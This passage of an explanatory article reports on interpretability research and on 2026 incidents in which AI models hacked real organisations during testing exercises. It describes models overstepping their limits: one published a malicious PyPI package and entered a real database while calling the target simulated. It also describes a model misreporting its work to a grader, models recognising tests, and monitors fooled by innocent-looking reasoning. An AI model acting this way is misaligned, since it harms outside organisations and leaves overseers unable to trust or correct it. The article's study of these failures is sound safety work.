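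**1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%**

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them, which is too low to rule out a 1% error rate. Running the method on real use was a better check. It flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing tests.

The researchers took this 4% as a rough noise level. On 10 of 16 tests, the method flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. But 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate as high as 12%, so a score only slightly above 5% is weak evidence of anything beyond noise.

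They made two further checks. When they pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with being tested, the tool reported more suspicion on all six tests they tried, and less when they pushed the other way. This shows that the tool can detect a signal the researchers put there, though naturally occurring suspicion might look different. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more like real requests. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from somebody who had just made a compound in the lab. The tool never reported more suspicion after the rewrite and often reported less, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. This second check is better because it changes the model's situation without directly altering its activations.

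Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat the results as a measure of how strongly the model suspected a test. A score of 20% doesn't mean the model thought it was being tested 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the tool found suspicion less often than the model voiced it, apparently because the 50 tokens it read, out of several thousand, usually didn't include the relevant passage.

The audit's most convincing reading concerned early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language, and they then found training data like this. Anyone with access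 to the data could confirm the fault in it without trusting the tool.

In another case, researchers used the readings to judge whether the model had lied. They gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate white-box method confirmed that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. That explains where the answer came from, but it is harder to establish that the model had no plan to deceive, because the tool that produced the descriptions may miss things.

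The practical results were therefore a diagnosis of faulty training data and a plan to check for unspoken test awareness in future audits.

### What the models believed while they were hacking

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed a similar break-in days earlier. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. Anthropic's four incidents all took place in hacking exercises, where a model has to find hidden data in a fictional company's network. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open.

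In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably security companies' scanners. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a real company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

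In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements as true and said that the models seemed to have believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September, it published a longer assessment and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Most of the evidence for this change came from behavioural tests. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to different copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but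 it still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

These experiments show that the model's interpretation of the evidence was biased and that its stated doubts hardly affected what it did. Anthropic then used white-box tools to investigate whether the model internally represented the internet as real, which the experiments do not show.

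One tool measured how closely each activation resembled those that usually precede a particular word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. The natural language autoencoder gave a more direct reading. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not.

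The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would do the same when a model is working in a simulation and knows it. The figure may also reflect an artifact, because the part of the tool that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model under study, and separate copies of Mythos 5 usually recognised this evidence as real. If an activation recorded only that a payment page had loaded, the tool might have added that the page was real.

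Anthropic also looked for signs that the models were making excuses. It questioned an unreleased research model, which had been in another of the incidents, about what it would do if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers the model said it would stop and then carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The tool consistently described 10 of these answers as rationalisation. It found no such pattern in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is the right comparison to make, but there may have been few answers to compare. If they were the other 15 in which the model said it would stop, then even if rationalisation were equally common in both groups, the chance of finding none would be:

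**(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 48%**

A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may also just summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic raises this objection itself. It calls the readings for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and says they weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Of all its methods, it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

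In a third incident, behavioural tests explained much of what happened without researchers having to look inside the model. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It wrote openly that the website was real, so researchers had to explain why it went ahead. When they replayed the run, the model took some action against the site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a firmer note from the user cut it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether access appeared to be permitted.

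### Why developers want something besides written reasoning

The incidents also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's AI monitor, which reads transcripts for sabotage and reckless behaviour. When researchers ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning is not a general solution, since the monitor caught the research model only because that model had written down that it was causing harm.

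*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

Models can also omit important information from their written reasoning. During training, researchers told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the autoencoder's descriptions did, and they described the false line as a way to mislead the grader. Opus 4.6 likewise recognised more tests than its predecessor but mentioned them less often.

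Accidental training on written reasoning may make this worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces some cases of such training to faults in the company's training systems. In April 2026 the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for various problems and put them back only after fixing them.

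More realistic tests could also help, but models may still recognize them as simulations. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In each of those harmful runs, the newer models had first written, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test cannot show what they would have done if they had thought it was real. An instrument that could read what they actually believed would be very useful here, which helps explain why developers keep using tools they do not fully trust.

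### How much a reading has to prove

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most ambitious case for such an instrument in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He imagined something like an MRI for AI that would examine a finished model and reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and he set a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. He argued that developers may soon release extremely capable systems, and that a model clever enough to deceive them may never be caught, so developers who wait for bad behaviour before acting could act too late.

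Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, has moved away from seeking a near-complete understanding of networks, as its leader, Neel Nanda, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* in December 2025. The team now looks for practical tasks that researchers can measure on today's models, and judges methods by whether they help with those tasks. Even researchers who start from curiosity have about two weeks before they must propose such a task.

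Nanda's main example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had seemed to stop misbehaving in tests but had only become better at recognising them. Researchers made it less likely to treat a prompt as a test, using only the difference in activations between a prompt about a test and one about real use. This required almost no understanding of how the network works. Nor did it require a trustworthy reading of the model's beliefs, because the final evidence was still behaviour. But the researchers were now testing a slightly altered model, which might behave differently from the one they planned to release.

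Nanda also thinks white-box tools could help when a model does something alarming, such as putting a security hole in important code. The model might have been confused, and a company is unlikely to respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. Anthropic attempted such an account in its investigation of Mythos 5, although replaying the transcript contributed more than reading activations did.

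Nanda argued in an earlier essay, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, that these tools should be one layer of defence among several.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less about what the tools can do now than about what to aim for. A tool that suggests explanations can be wrong most of the time, as the Opus 4.6 descriptions were about specific details, so long as each suggestion is cheap to check. A tool that declares a model safe has to meet a much higher standard. Suppose that the chance a model is dangerous is 10%, and that a scan catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan:

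**(10 ÷ 90) × 20% ≈ 0.022, a probability of about 2.2%**

That would be a large improvement on any existing tool, but 2.2% might still be far too high for a system that could do catastrophic harm. Partial understanding is a particular problem when looking for deception, because the deception could be in whatever the tool fails to read. It matters much less for finding mistranslated training data.

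People who put more weight on behavioural tests can point out that these already produce most of the findings, including the bias in Mythos 5's reasoning and the importance of permission to Opus 4.7. Behaviour also seems to influence official judgements more than activations do. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems would tamper with them, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to the hacking incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). This fits Redwood Research's prediction that decision-makers will respond to behaviour more than to activations.

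The best reply is that the behavioural tests gave no warning. Anthropic says its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. Researchers wrote that test after the incident, when they knew what to look for. But Anthropic's white-box tools had given no warning either.

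Automatic filters already have considerable authority for narrower purposes. Anthropic used probe scores to test the filters that block cyberattacks in its released models, and each filter flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three main incidents. One flag is enough to end a session. A filter only has to recognise an attack, not the model's reasons for it, and researchers can find plenty of known cases.

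### Who checks the readings

Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Its four arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and an assessment of the current models' behaviour and aims. Each alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" if their errors are reasonably independent, but a model that recognised tests could undermine more than one of them. The report lists undetected test awareness among its limitations.

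METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but could not examine a model's activations themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but removed nothing, and the reviewers say its comments did not change their conclusions.

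METR has sometimes had access to more material. Anthropic gave it an unredacted report and other materials for *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Opus 4.6. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. In November, METR reviewed a different part of the August report, on AI that speeds up AI research, with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic had said they had not reached. One case can't show that better access caused the disagreement, but a reviewer who sees only the developer's summary is less likely to find grounds for one.

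The hacking incidents have received more outside scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs of its own hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside an independent report on those runs. For the four earlier incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and let employees share confidential information for an initial eight weeks.

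Anthropic has also published the full transcript of the PyPI incident, so anyone can check its account of what Mythos 5 did and wrote. The claim that the model privately registered the internet as real is harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their autoencoders for several open models, but outsiders would need Mythos 5's activations to repeat the readings in this case.
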